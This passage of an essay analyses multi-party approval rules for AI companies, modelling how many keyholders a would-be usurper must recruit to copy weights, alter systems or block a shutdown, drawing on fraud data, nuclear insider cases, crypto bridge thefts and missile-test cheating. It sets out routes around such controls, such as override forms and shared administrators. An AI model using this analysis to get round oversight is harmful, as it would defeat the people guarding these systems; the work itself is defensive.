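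Now suppose the appointee is already won and the company can afford one repair.

| Repair | Ordinary approval | Changing the system | Override | Effective count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Require 5 of 7 keyholders | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Add a second reviewer for system changes | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Replace the appointee with an independent officer | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Raising the threshold from three to five does not change the number of people who would have to collude, although it looks like the most serious reform and would probably annoy the researchers most. Adding the second reviewer doesn't change it either. Replacing one signatory on the rarely used override form doubles the number. Abolishing the override would also double it, but would leave the company with no way to act when the keyholders are out of reach.

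After that repair, all three routes need two people, and strengthening only one of them no longer helps. To make every route need three people, the company would have to require four keyholders, two reviewers and three independent officers. If the appointee has yet to be won over, all three routes already need two people before the repair, so replacing him gains nothing.

Requiring an independent custodian to switch on access to the model in person would work in both cases, because all three routes end with that step. Every route would then need one more recruit, raising the count from 2 to 3, or from 1 to 2. In the fault tree, the custodian sits above the OR, on the single path that all the routes share. The gain lasts only as long as the administrator can't remove the custodian and nobody can use the override to skip that step.

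The repairs also depend on who fills each role. If the appointee also reviews system changes, the executive needs to recruit only the administrator to use that route, so replacing the appointee on the override form leaves the effective count at one. If the appointee also holds a key, ordinary approval takes only one recruit too. The company would then have to remove him from all three roles to raise the count back to two, and it would see this only if it listed the people in each role by name.

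The ranking of the routes changes if the collusion must stay secret. Suppose every keyholder receives notice of each request, system change and override, and that the administrator, the reviewer and the officers hold no keys. If the appointee has been won over, ordinary approval takes six keyholders, two to act and four to keep quiet. Changing the system takes eight people, and the override takes seven. The smallest number of people who can collude in secret is therefore six. Replacing the appointee doesn't change that number, because ordinary approval doesn't use the override.

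Sending the same notices to an outside evaluator would raise the secret number to seven but leave the open number at one. How much this helps depends on what the executive wants from the model. If he needs it for months of work, the company can cut off his access once the evaluator speaks up, and he loses most of that work. If he needs it for only one night, to produce a plan he can carry out with other tools, he already has the plan by the time anyone reads the notice.

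## Choosing how many approvals to require, and from how many people

In the worked example above, requiring five approvals instead of three gained the company nothing, because an emergency override needed only one recruit. Once a company has closed such gaps, the numbers in the rule start to matter. Raising m, the number of approvals, forces the usurper to recruit more people. But more keyholders must also be awake, reachable and persuaded before a legitimate request can go ahead, which makes the action slower and occasionally impossible.

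Raising n, the number of people who can approve, makes it easier to find enough of them on a given day, but it also makes it easier for the usurper to find enough who will collude. Under a 3-of-7 rule, the usurper needs only one of 35 possible trios to collude, and adding an eighth keyholder raises the number of possible trios to 56.

### The chance that enough keyholders would collude

Suppose each keyholder has the same probability p of being corruptible, meaning that he or she would join the usurper if asked, and that one keyholder's honesty has no bearing on another's. The chance that three particular keyholders are corruptible and the other four are not is p³(1 − p)⁴. There are 35 trios, so the chance that exactly three of the seven are corruptible is 35p³(1 − p)⁴. Four or more would also be enough, so the full answer adds the matching terms for four, five, six and seven. In general:

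P(at least m of n) = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), summed over k from m to n

C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k people out of n. The same formula gives the chance that enough keyholders are available, if p is each keyholder's chance of being able to respond in time.

The table assumes that each keyholder has a 5% chance of being corruptible (the figure ICANN uses for its trusted people) and a 90% chance of being available. Both numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured either for an AI company.

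| Rule | Possible groups | Enough are corruptible | Enough are corruptible if the usurper holds a key | Enough are available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-of-2 | 1 | 0.25% | 5% | 81% |
| 2-of-3 | 3 | 0.73% | 9.8% | 97.2% |
| 3-of-7 | 35 | 0.38% | 3.3% | 99.98% |
| 4-of-7 | 35 | 0.019% | 0.22% | 99.7% |
| 5-of-7 | 21 | 0.0006% | 0.009% | 97.4% |
| 3-of-14 | 364 | 3.0% | 13.5% | Over 99.99% |

A 3-of-7 rule requires more approvals than a 2-of-2 rule but is slightly easier to corrupt, because the usurper can choose among many trios. The extra people improve availability. Absences block approval about one time in five under a 2-of-2 rule and almost never under a 3-of-7 rule.

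The 2-of-3 and 5-of-7 rules are about equally available, but 2-of-3 is about 1,200 times as likely to have enough corruptible keyholders. Moving from 3-of-7 to 4-of-7 also looks worthwhile. Both rules have 35 possible groups of approvers, but 4-of-7 requires one more corruptible person in each group, which cuts the risk by a factor of about 19. The drawback is that 4-of-7 fails for lack of available people about one time in 370. ICANN uses 3-of-7 for signing and 5-of-7 for rebuilding its backup key, which fits the table, since signing has to happen on schedule and rebuilding is rare.

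Multiplying the number of possible groups of m keyholders by p^m gives a quick way to compare rules without the full formula. For 3-of-7, that is 35 divided by 8,000, or 0.44%. The result is a little high because it counts some cases more than once (if four keyholders are corruptible, they form four corruptible trios). Doubling the keyholders from 7 to 14 increases the number of trios tenfold and the risk eightfold, with little gain in availability, which was already close to perfect.

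A usurper who holds a key is much more likely to succeed under every rule. Under 3-of-7, the chance rises from 0.38% to 3.3%, because the usurper needs only two corruptible people among the other six. A company worried about its own executives should probably use that column rather than the one before it.

The smallest probabilities are the least reliable. If each keyholder's chance of being corruptible were 20% instead of 5%, the figure for 3-of-7 would rise about 39-fold, to 15%, and the figure for 5-of-7 would rise nearly 800-fold, to 0.47%. The calculation multiplies by p once for each recruit needed, so a higher threshold magnifies any error in p. It is also wrong if the keyholders are alike, for instance because they share an employer.

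### The risk of asking

Even if enough willing people exist, the usurper still has to find them, and a wrong guess can end the plot.

Suppose each person the usurper approaches joins with probability a, reports the approach with probability b, and otherwise refuses but stays silent. A silent refusal costs the usurper nothing except one candidate, so only the people who join or report affect the outcome. Among those people, a fraction a/(a + b) join. To gain m recruits before anybody reports, the usurper needs m of them in a row to join:

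chance of success ≤ (a / (a + b))^m

Here m counts only the recruits the usurper still needs. With a at 5%, b at 50% and three recruits to find, the chance is at most 1 in 1,331. If people are instead as likely to join as to report, it is at most 1 in 8. These numbers are also illustrative.

The formula gives only an upper limit because the usurper may run out of people to ask. The next table gives the exact chance of finding three recruits when each person has a 5% chance of joining.

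| Chance that each person reports | 7 people to ask | 14 people to ask | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.064% | 0.075% | 0.075% |
| 5% | 0.32% | 2.0% | 12.5% |

A large n is much more dangerous in an organization where people rarely report attempts to recruit them, because the usurper can keep asking and every extra candidate is another chance. If half of the people approached would report the attempt, extra candidates hardly help the usurper, who will probably be caught after one or two attempts.

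The best remedy also depends on how many people the usurper can ask. Suppose there are seven keyholders, each with a 5% chance of reporting the request. Requiring five approvals instead of three lowers the usurper's chance of success from 0.32% to about 1 in 180,000, while keeping three approvals but raising each keyholder's chance of reporting to 50% lowers it only to 0.064%. If the usurper can ask an unlimited number of people, better reporting helps far more than a higher threshold. Requiring five approvals then leaves a 3.1% chance of success, while requiring three with a 50% chance of reporting leaves 0.08%. A high threshold therefore suits a short list of named keyholders. Where almost any employee can approve, as may be true of access to Anthropic's weights, the company should first make sure that employees can safely report a suspicious request.

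The least realistic assumption is that a is the same for everyone. In Singh's account of coups, described at the start, officers join the side they expect to win. If keyholders do the same, each recruit makes the next easier to get. Suppose the first person joins with probability 5% and reports with probability 50%, but once somebody has joined, the others are equally likely to join or report. The chance of gaining three recruits is then 1 in 44, compared with 1 in 1,331 if the first person's probabilities applied to everyone. A usurper would also begin with the people who seem most sympathetic and sound them out with hints that are hard to report.

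### Evidence from fraud and insider crime

To estimate *a*, someone would have to count every time a person asked a colleague to join a plot, including when the colleague said no. Crime statistics leave out most of the refusals, but they can still give some idea of how common collusion is among people who break the rules.

The largest recent sample is in ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026). ACFE, the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, surveyed its members about people who had defrauded their own employers and received 2,402 usable cases from 143 countries and territories. One person acted alone in 51% of the cases, two acted together in 18%, and three or more in 31%. The median loss was $55,000 for a single perpetrator, $125,000 for two, and $324,000 for three or more.

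Missouri's guidance on separating duties states that collusion is much less likely than one person misbehaving alone. The near-even split between lone and collusive frauds doesn't refute this principle, though it appears to count against it. Controls that require two people stop some lone thieves, so collusive frauds make up a larger share of those that still happen. The 49% figure is also only the share of known frauds that involved several people, whereas a company choosing m needs to know the chance that a given colleague would agree to collude. The share could be 49% whether one employee in ten would collude or one in ten thousand.

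The sample probably also overstates collusion, because ACFE asked each examiner for the largest case they had investigated in the period, and frauds by several people tend to be larger. Some accomplices were also outsiders, such as vendors, who can help a thief by sending a false invoice but can't supply a missing approval. When ACFE asked who else took part, 48% of the answers were other employees, 29% were vendors and 11% were customers.

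In the data, groups of three or more were more common than pairs. This matters for the formulas because such groups should be much rarer than pairs if corruptible people are rare and each person is corruptible independently of the others. The bias toward large cases may explain part of this. The pattern would also fit the idea that recruiting gets easier once somebody has joined.

*Insider Crime* (Hoffman, Meyer and colleagues, 1990), a study for the US Department of Energy, examined 62 crimes that employees had committed against their employers, as a guide to possible crimes at nuclear sites. Lone insiders committed 18 of them, groups of insiders committed 12, and insiders working with outsiders committed 32. Eight of those 32 also involved more than one insider, so 20 of the 62 crimes (32%) had at least two insiders.

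Pairs committed four of the 12 conspiracies that involved only insiders, and two others involved about 50 people each. In most of the 12, the conspirators didn't need one another to reach what they stole. Hoffman and colleagues think the conspiracy served as "psychological reinforcement", with each person encouraging the others. Only two of the crimes, both in post offices, required the help of a specific person. These people mostly drifted into theft together, which is quite different from a plotter recruiting three keyholders because a rule requires three approvals. Still, the cases suggest that colleagues who trust one another can talk each other into wrongdoing, so keyholders who work side by side may be a poor choice.

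Money was the motive in 11 of the 12 cases. In the exception, which may be the most useful case for thinking about a power grab, two employees of a nuclear power plant damaged fuel to draw attention to what they considered unsafe storage. Both had come from the US Navy's nuclear programme and had passed thorough screening. A usurper could also appeal to someone's conscience, by saying that a rival is about to do something terrible and that the rules prevent anyone from stopping it.

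The RAND study describes its sample as selective and purely descriptive, and the sample is small. The study began with 97 incidents, dropped 22, mostly for lack of information, and lost another 13 because the organizations would not cooperate. None of the victims had security comparable to that of a nuclear site. One was a bank that didn't enforce its rules against any employee opening the vault alone, and a supervisor opened it at night. That case is evidence about unenforced rules and has little bearing on how hard it is to find a second person willing to collude.

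Bunn and Sagan (2014), in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, say that about 10% of the cases in the RAND data were insider conspiracies, but RAND's own count is 12 out of 62, or 19%. They also cite a survey of nuclear security experts from most of the countries that hold weapons-usable material. Nobody in the survey rated a group of insiders as a highly credible threat, and only a few called it even somewhat credible. Yet in 1998 a group of insiders at one of Russia's largest nuclear weapons facilities tried to steal 18.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, potentially enough for a bomb.

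Bunn and Sagan also describe the 2004 robbery of the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland. The bank's vault opened only if two managers worked together, so the robbers took the families of two managers hostage. They left with £26 million and, by Bunn and Sagan's account, didn't have to persuade either manager to join them. Bunn and Sagan chose their cases because something had gone wrong in each, so the cases show that insider conspiracies happen but not how often.

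CRDF Global's *The Enduring Need to Protect Nuclear Material from Insider Threats*, however, reports that only 3 of 40 attacks on nuclear facilities involved insiders, partly because terrorist leaders find it hard to recruit them without an employer or an intelligence agency noticing. This suggests that b, the chance of a report, may be high when the recruiter is a terrorist. An employee who gets such an offer from a stranger knows at once that it is wrong, but might take much longer to reach that conclusion about a request from the chief executive, and might not know whom to tell.

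### How likely people are to report

Tips uncovered 43% of the frauds in the ACFE data, almost three times as many as any other method, and 55% of the tips came from employees. These figures suggest that employee tips exposed about a quarter of the cases. Most of those employees had presumably noticed something rather than turned down an offer to join the fraud, so this share is not an estimate of b. The typical fraud also ran for 12 months before anyone detected it, whereas a usurper who needs three approvals to use a model for one night would finish long before then.

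A report also has to reach someone who will act on it. Bunn and Sagan describe Sharif Mobley, who worked at five American nuclear power plants between 2002 and 2008 and was later arrested in Yemen over alleged involvement with al-Qaeda. He had called non-Muslim colleagues infidels and warned fellow union members to look out if a holy war came. The rules required workers to report suspicious behaviour, but apparently none did. In a study of computer sabotage that Bunn and Sagan cite, 97% of the saboteurs had already worried a supervisor or colleague, and their organizations had ignored the signs.

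In the formula, b should therefore include only the reports that lead someone to intervene. It is likely to be lower when the usurper is powerful. ACFE found that owners and executives who committed fraud received no punishment from the organization in 12% of cases, compared with 2% for ordinary employees. Some of those executives owned the business, which helps explain the difference. Employees also have less reason to report a boss they expect to go unpunished.

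### Screening the keyholders

A company can also try to lower p by choosing its keyholders carefully. Background checks seem to help only a little, because most of the perpetrators in ACFE's data had nothing for a check to find. 88% had never been charged with or convicted of fraud, and ASIS International (2026), a security professionals' association, reports that 88% raised no red flags in their checks before hiring. Bunn and Sagan make the same point with Leonid Smirnov, who stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from a Russian plant in 1992 after working there for many years as a trusted employee.

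The obvious response is to keep checking people after they have the job. The US military does this for people with nuclear duties under the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015). According to *AF improves its personnel reliability program* (Colón-Francia and Fortner, 2014), the programme aims to ensure that these people are of sound mind and body, on duty and off. Commanders assess them constantly, and doctors, personnel offices and peers also take part. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Personnel Reliability Program Reworked* reports that in 2012 the programme covered 12,000 airmen and took nearly 38,000 hours of administrative work at their bases, or a little over three hours per person. At that rate, seven keyholders would require about 22 hours.

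The rate at which such a programme removes people is a poor estimate of p, because the programme looks for people who are unfit for the work, and many of them would never join a plot. The rate includes people who lose nuclear duties because of an illness, but misses conspirators who are healthy and do their jobs well. If commanders removed 5% of their people in a year, that wouldn't support ICANN's 5%. A high rate could mean that the force is unreliable or that its commanders are strict. The rate could still help estimate availability, since a company that suspends keyholders for health or personal reasons needs enough others to carry on.

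Screening also works less well when the usurper runs the organization. Employers tend to trust people who are loyal to the institution and its leaders, but a keyholder who is very loyal to the chief executive may be the most likely to approve whatever he asks for. To guard against this, a company would need to look for people who have refused a superior, and few hiring processes reward that.

### When more people make things less secure

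After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts called for more guards at American nuclear facilities. Sagan (2004) argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that additional guards might make a facility less secure. Each of his three reasons has a counterpart in an approval rule.

Adding guards can create what engineers call a common-mode error, in which a single fault defeats several safeguards at once, because any new guard might be the insider who lets the attackers in. The assassination of Indira Gandhi, India's prime minister, is an example. Her government had cracked down violently on Sikh separatists in June 1984, and after death threats against her, officials deployed extra security personnel at her residence. They suggested keeping Sikh bodyguards to the outer perimeter, but she refused for political reasons. On 31 October two of her Sikh guards killed her. According to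 Bunn and Sagan, one was a long-standing favourite and the other was newly added. Guards also seem to bring risk as well as protection in RAND's data, where they committed 41% of the crimes against guarded targets.

Another reason is social shirking, where each person makes less effort because others are on duty. Five approvers may each assume that the other four have read the request. Shirking lets a usurper get approvals from people who never learn what they have approved, even though it doesn't make anyone more corruptible.

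Sagan's remaining reason is overcompensation, which means that people who feel safer take bigger risks. An AI company that feels protected by a 5-of-7 rule might stop checking its logs, or decide not to delete a model that has no safeguards.

In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, a reply published alongside Sagan's article, Bunn (2004) accepted that Sagan had identified real effects but argued that nobody knew how large they were. In one of Sagan's examples, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If any one effective guard is enough to stop an attack, two guards are 84% effective together, five are only 56% effective, and six are useless. Bunn instead assumed that each new guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15% of its current level. Combined effectiveness then rises to about 92% with five guards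 and declines only slowly after that. With a reduction of 5%, it climbs to nearly 100% and stays there for well over a dozen guards.

Bunn also described ways more guards could help. A lone traitor among five guards facing three attackers may decide the fight, but a traitor among 20 guards probably won't. Guards who think they are hopelessly outnumbered may run away. A very small force can't spare anyone for a two-person rule, while a larger one can require two people for critical tasks, or three, as the guards of Russia's nuclear weapons do. But he worried that an organization in a hurry to hire may check and train its recruits less carefully.

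Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, later simulated adding guards to a simple security system and found support for two of Sagan's three hypotheses, including common-mode error. A simulation can show that the argument is internally consistent, but its result depends on how strong the modeller assumes each effect to be, which is the difficulty Bunn described.

The disagreement is easier to resolve for approval rules than for guards, because one treacherous guard may be able to let attackers in, while one treacherous keyholder under a 3-of-7 rule can't approve anything alone. Sagan's common-mode worry applies mainly to adding keyholders without raising m, the number of approvals required. The binomial table supports the worry in that case, since the risk rises eightfold between 3-of-7 and 3-of-14. The worry is much weaker when m rises too. Shirking is a better reason to be wary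 of a high m, because each extra approver may make the others less careful.

Bunn's solution was to collect data from the mock attacks that American nuclear facilities hold with equipment like that used in laser tag. Outside teams would design the exercises to measure how the size of a guard force affects its performance. An AI company could similarly send its keyholders occasional test requests that they should refuse. This would measure how carefully they read and, if the request was alarming enough, how many of them report it. The tests would be less useful for estimating a, because refusing a stranger's test request is much easier than refusing a friend who offers you a share of power.

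### Rare, frequent and urgent actions

Since the probabilities are so uncertain, it is better to base m and n on the action itself than on a target probability such as one in a million. Relevant considerations include how often people need the action, whether anyone can undo it, and what happens if it is delayed.

Copying model weights out of the company is rare and irreversible, so a high threshold suits it. If too few keyholders are available to meet a 5-of-7 rule one day in 39, the requester can try again the next day. If availability on different days is independent, both attempts will fail only about one time in 1,500. Any three keyholders can also block the action by refusing, which might be intolerable for daily work but is reasonable for an irreversible step. The company should keep the number of keyholders small enough that it has considered each one individually. Adding people for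 convenience provides availability that such a rare action doesn't need.

Five approvals are probably too many for ordinary fine-tuning runs. If a research team makes 200 requests a month, the approvers would have to make 1,000 decisions, and they would probably grow as careless as Anthropic's command reviewers did. People will probably review requests carefully only if each one needs no more than one approval besides the requester's. The company can save the higher threshold for the few runs that matter most, such as changes to a model that many people will use.

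Frequent actions need a large pool of approvers, which normally helps a usurper who can choose whom to ask. If any one of 20 coworkers can give the single approval required, and each has a 5% chance of being corruptible, there is a 64% chance that at least one of them is. If the system picks the approver at random, the chance of getting a corruptible one falls to 5% per request, and each failed attempt gives somebody another chance to report it. Random selection also helps when more approvals are required. With three approvers drawn at random from 14, the chance that all three are corruptible is 1 in 8,000, compared with a 3.0% chance that a usurper who can pick any three will find enough corruptible people. Random selection loses this advantage if the requester controls the draw or can cancel and redraw without anyone noticing.

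The opposite reasoning applies to shutting down a dangerous AI system, where delay is the main risk. A usurper may want to keep the system running, so the important number is how many people it takes to block a shutdown. Under a 5-of-7 rule, three refusals block it, so a usurper who holds a key needs only two recruits. Under a 1-of-7 rule, the same usurper must recruit all six other keyholders. A low threshold is therefore both safer against a usurper and faster in an emergency.

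The drawback is that any one person can stop the system by mistake or out of malice. If each person again has a 5% chance of being corruptible, there is a 30% chance that at least one of seven people is. That is acceptable if an unnecessary stop loses only a few hours of work. The company can let any one person stop the system but require several to restart it, so that nobody can wrongly restart it alone.

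A rule that lets one person shut down a system works only if stopping that system is the safe outcome. A usurper might want to switch off the monitoring of a model, or an AI system that is defending the company's network against an intruder, and this rule would let him do either alone. If harm could follow before anyone turned the system back on, shutting it down should require as many approvals as an irreversible action.

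## How keyholders from one organization lower the count

The probabilities in the last section are based on the assumption that each keyholder's honesty is independent of the others', which is a poor assumption for seven people who work for the same company. Whatever persuades one of them to approve a bad request, such as an order from the chief executive, may well persuade the other six, so the usurper could get several approvals with little more effort than it takes to get one.

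### What colleagues have in common

The most obvious problem is that the keyholders share a boss, who can order them to approve a request, promote those who do and dismiss those who don't. Keyholders who would report a stranger's bribe may still obey their own manager. A 3-of-7 rule still requires three of them to knowingly approve, but a usurper who has recruited the boss doesn't have to persuade them one at a time, and a usurper who is the boss may not have to persuade anybody. If everyone obeys the boss, all seven keyholders are in the same position as the appointee in the worked example of the AI company, who signed whatever the chief executive gave him. Choosing keyholders from different departments helps against a department head, but not against the chief executive, to whom they all ultimately report.

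Shared loyalty and shared habits can have the same effect even when no one gives an order. A company tends to hire people who believe in its mission, and they spend years discussing the same rivals and dangers. An argument that convinces one of them has a fair chance of convincing another. Habits probably matter more often. If everyone at the company approves requests within a minute of receiving them, seven keyholders may be no more careful than one.

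Shared computers and administrators weaken the rule even if every keyholder is incorruptible. Google's engineers warned that one intruder could compromise all the approvers if they use centrally managed workstations. Google's *Building Secure and Reliable Systems* says the classic remedy is to give each person two workstations, an ordinary one for email and the web and a more trusted one for sensitive systems. But people wanted much the same features on both, and the second set was expensive and hard to sustain once managers stopped thinking about the threat. That is partly why the book recommends confirming risky requests on a phone. But if one department manages both the phones and the workstations, its administrators may still control both.

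The same book describes a shared authorization system that lets Google's engineers add multi-party approval to actions across many services through "a single configuration change". This spares each team from writing its own error-prone version. Presumably whoever can make that change can also reverse it, which would allow the action to go ahead without m approvals, however large m is.

A shared owner, funder or government can link keyholders who work for different organizations. Their employers may be subsidiaries of the same parent company, or a research institute and a start-up that depend on the same investor. Every organization in a country is subject to the same police and courts. A rule that only requires keyholders to have different employers would not rule out these links.

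### A risk that a higher threshold cannot reduce

Let c be the chance that a usurper captures an organization as a whole, so that all its keyholders approve whatever the usurper wants. If nobody captures it, let each keyholder have the same 5% chance of being corruptible as before, and let B be the binomial chance that at least m of the n keyholders are. When all the keyholders work for one firm:

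chance of failure = c + (1 − c) × B

If c is 1%, a made-up figure like the 5%, then a 3-of-7 rule has a B of 0.38% and fails 1.4% of the time. A 5-of-7 rule has a B of only about six in a million, but it still fails 1.0% of the time.

If the seven keyholders come from seven different organizations, capturing one organization gives the usurper just one approval. Each keyholder's chance of approving wrongly rises slightly, to 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05, or 5.95%, and the binomial formula gives the chance that enough of them approve wrongly.

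| Rule | Seven keyholders in one firm | Seven keyholders in seven organizations |
|---|---|---|
| 3-of-7 | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| 5-of-7 | 1.0% | 14 in a million |
| 7-of-7 | 1.0% | 3 in a billion |

If all the keyholders work for one firm, raising the threshold m cannot reduce the risk below the chance that the firm is captured, even if the rule requires unanimity. Raising it from three to five cuts the risk by about a quarter in one firm, but by a factor of more than 400 across seven organizations.

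The 1% may be far too low for the most important case here, a chief executive who plans to seize power. That executive may already control the firm, and a rule whose seven keyholders all work there would then be certain to fail. If only one of the seven works there, a 5-of-7 rule still requires four of the other six to be corruptible, and the chance of that is about one in 5,900.

Few companies could find seven suitable organizations, but a mix of insiders and outsiders also works if it includes enough outsiders. In the next table, the 5-of-7 rule still applies and every outsider comes from a different organization.

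| Keyholders from the company | Approvals still missing after its capture | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 6 or 7 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 4 | 1 | 0.17% |
| 3 | 2 | 0.021% |
| 2 | 3 | 0.003% |

Replacing one or two of the seven employees with outsiders barely reduces the risk, because the remaining employees can still approve the action alone. Replacing a third cuts the risk about sixfold, and replacing a fourth cuts the remaining risk about eightfold. A company that adds a single respected outsider to its list may look much more accountable without changing the count.

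### What seven colleagues are worth

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources, such as people who tend to err together, is worth a smaller number of independent ones. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* explains that they find this number by working out how much error remains after someone consults the correlated experts, then asking how many independent experts would leave the same amount.

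In the simplest case there are n equally good experts, and the errors of any two have correlation r. The variance of their average error is (1 + (n − 1)r)/n times that of a single expert. For k independent experts it would be 1/k times. Setting the two equal and solving for k gives:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Seven keyholders with a correlation of r = 0.5 are therefore worth 7/4, or 1.75, independent ones. Adding more barely helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r, which is 2 here. Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, say an additional correlated expert usually contributes surprisingly little.

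Under a 3-of-7 rule, a usurper still needs three approvals, even when the effective number is 1.75. The formula measures the precision of an average, not how many keyholders must approve. The requirement would still be three if the seven agreed about everything, making both r and the effective number 1.

The effective number is also a poor guide to how likely the rule is to fail. In the example with a 1% chance of capture, the correlation between two colleagues is only 0.16 and the seven are worth 3.6 independent keyholders, yet the 5-of-7 rule fails about 700 times as often as it does with seven separate organizations. The correlation doesn't determine the failure rate either, because it describes only pairs of people and the rule fails when five go wrong together. If the same average and correlation came from honesty varying gradually between firms (the beta-binomial model), the failure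 rate would be about 0.5% instead of 1.0%.

The formula fits much better when applied to honest reviewers looking for mistakes, since they resemble experts making estimates. Seven engineers who learned from the same manual may catch few errors that two of them would have missed.

### Two bridges with fewer keyholders than they seemed to have

Cryptocurrency bridges have already tested some of this with real money. A bridge lets people move assets from one blockchain to another by locking them on the first and issuing equivalents on the second. A group of computers, called validators or nodes, must jointly approve the release of the locked assets, which can be worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

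The Ronin bridge, which served the online game Axie Infinity, required signatures from five of nine validators. Sky Mavis, the company behind the game, ran four, so the fifth signature was supposed to come from outside the company. One of the other validators belonged to the Axie DAO, a separate organization connected with the game. According to Ronin's *Back to Building*, Sky Mavis asked the DAO for help in November 2021 because it was struggling to handle a large number of users, and the DAO allowed Sky Mavis to sign transactions on its behalf. The arrangement ended the next month, but nobody revoked the permission.

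In March 2022 an attacker compromised one Sky Mavis employee, got into the company's systems, and from there obtained all five signatures. The attacker took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a token pegged to the dollar. Sky Mavis noticed six days later, after a user couldn't withdraw 5,000 ether. The FBI attributed the theft to the Lazarus Group, hackers based in North Korea.

The attacker was an intruder who recruited nobody. A usurper inside Sky Mavis would have needed only the staff who could operate its systems, and the four remaining validators could not have stopped them. If the DAO's permission had expired automatically, as permission to access Anthropic's weights does, anyone in control of Sky Mavis would have been one signature short.

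Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022) explains that Sky Mavis had set the threshold at five because some validators kept falling behind the chain or getting stuck. Five of nine also happens to fit Shamir's recommended proportion. After the attack, the company raised the threshold to eight, three more signatures than the attacker had. It also blamed the small number of validators and planned to expand to 21, and eventually to more than 100.

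That diagnosis seems only partly right. A bridge with 21 validators and a threshold of 11 would be no safer if one company could produce 11 signatures. More validators help if they belong to people the company doesn't control. The bridge that was robbed nominally had five validators outside the company's control, exactly the number of refusals needed to block the theft, so losing even one of them made the theft possible.

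Multichain, another bridge, depended on a single person, according to its own team. It used multi-party computation, in which several computers each hold a share of a key and sign together without assembling the whole key. The claimant in *Fantom Foundation Ltd v Multichain Foundation Ltd and another* (Singapore High Court, 2024) said that an important term of Multichain's user agreement was that the nodes were "incapable of one-person control".

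Chinese police took Multichain's chief executive, known as Zhaojun, from his home on 21 May 2023. According to the team's statement, quoted in Crowdfund Insider's *Multichain Halts Operations as CEO Zhaojun’s Sister Now Detained by Chinese Authorities* (2023), the team then contacted the node operators and learned that their access keys no longer worked. The servers all ran under Zhaojun's personal cloud account, and nobody else on the team could log in.

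On 7 July, more than $127 million left the bridge. The court did not decide who was responsible. Multichain's companies took no part in the case, so the judge relied mainly on the claimant's account and made no finding on whether it was true.

If the team's statement is accurate, splitting the key into shares protected against someone who broke into one server, but the chief executive could use the key without recruiting anyone, and anyone else needed only his help or access to his account. The Block's *Multichain ceases operations as CEO's sister is detained in China* reports that the police took his computers, phones and hardware wallets, so a single arrest may have given a government access to every share. The arrangement was just as bad for availability, because the arrest also locked out the people who could have repaired the bridge. An AI company's auditors should therefore ask who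 holds the keys and who controls the accounts the approval system runs on.

### The missile officers who cheated

The bridges failed through shared machines and permissions, but at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, where crews stand ready to launch Minuteman missiles, the officers shared habits and bosses. The U.S. Air Force's *Defense Department Press Briefing by Senior Air Force Officials* (2014) described widespread cheating on the officers' monthly proficiency tests. Investigators had implicated 100 of roughly 200 missile officers and cleared nine. Some of the remaining 91 had sent, received or asked for answers, while others had known about the cheating and not reported it. The ring centred on four lieutenants or captains, whom PBS's *Four librarians core nuclear cheating ring* calls the "librarians".

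The evidence on the officers' phones ran from November 2011 to November 2013. Newstalk KGVO's *Nuke test cheating linked to flawed leadership* reports that investigators found it by accident while looking into possible drug use, and that the official report said the cheating might otherwise have stayed hidden. Deborah Lee James, the secretary of the Air Force, said that "if one person had spoken up, this could have been very different".

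If each of the 91 officers independently had a 5% chance of reporting the ring during those two years, the chance that all of them would stay silent was 0.95⁹¹, or just under 1%. Either each officer's chance of reporting was much lower than 5%, or their silence wasn't independent.

Their commanders seem to have contributed to the cheating unintentionally. None of the officers needed the answers to reach the 90% pass mark, but they felt pressure to score 100%, and commanders sometimes decided promotions by the scores alone. The investigation found that no commander had taken part in the cheating or known exactly how it worked. According to the Washington Examiner's *Nuke test cheating linked to flawed leadership*, it also found that leaders had pressed for high scores while tacitly condoning rule-bending. The Air Force removed nine of these leaders, and the commander of the whole wing resigned.

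The cause of the cheating is disputed, which matters for choosing keyholders. Lieutenant General Stephen Wilson, who commanded the missile force, told reporters that the cheating would probably never have happened without the three ringleaders whom investigators also suspected of drug offences. If so, better screening might have prevented it. A reporter replied that this didn't fit easily with the Air Force's other explanation, an unhealthy culture across the missile force. Wilson said that investigators had found no cheating at the other bases, but there they had mostly asked people and hadn't searched phones. Four people can start a ring, but their character doesn't explain why 87 others joined in or kept quiet. All of these officers worked under the personnel reliability programme.

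This doesn't justify using 45% as the chance that a missile officer is corruptible, because passing a friend an answer he doesn't need is very different from helping him launch a missile without orders. The silence seems more relevant to a company, where a usurper acting secretly also needs colleagues who notice something wrong to decide that it isn't their business.

### Requiring agreement from separate groups

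The simplest remedy is to limit how many of the required approvals may come from any one organization. ICANN's rule that its officers must come from separate organizations amounts to a limit of one. Under a 5-of-7 rule with a limit of two, a usurper who controls the company still needs three outsiders, no matter how many keyholders the company has.

Cryptographers can build similar rules into the key itself. *How to (Really) Share a Secret* (Simmons, 1990) came from Sandia National Laboratories, which designs parts of American nuclear weapons. Simmons assumed that some people were trustworthy but that nobody knew which, so any given person might be untrustworthy. One of his examples is a treaty under which an action needs the approval of two members of a Russian team and two members of an American team. If each team had four members, a plain 4-of-8 rule would let either country act alone.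 Under Simmons's rule, which he calls a compartmented scheme, all four Russians together cannot act unless two Americans agree.

Ghodosi, Pieprzyk and Safavi-Naini, in *Secret sharing in multilevel and compartmented groups*, describe a way to build a compartmented scheme. Each group uses Shamir's method to recover a partial secret, and combining the partial secrets produces the full one. A group that falls short of its own threshold contributes nothing, and surplus approvals in another group can't make up for it. But the members of a group are interchangeable, so a usurper can still pick the weakest people in each group.

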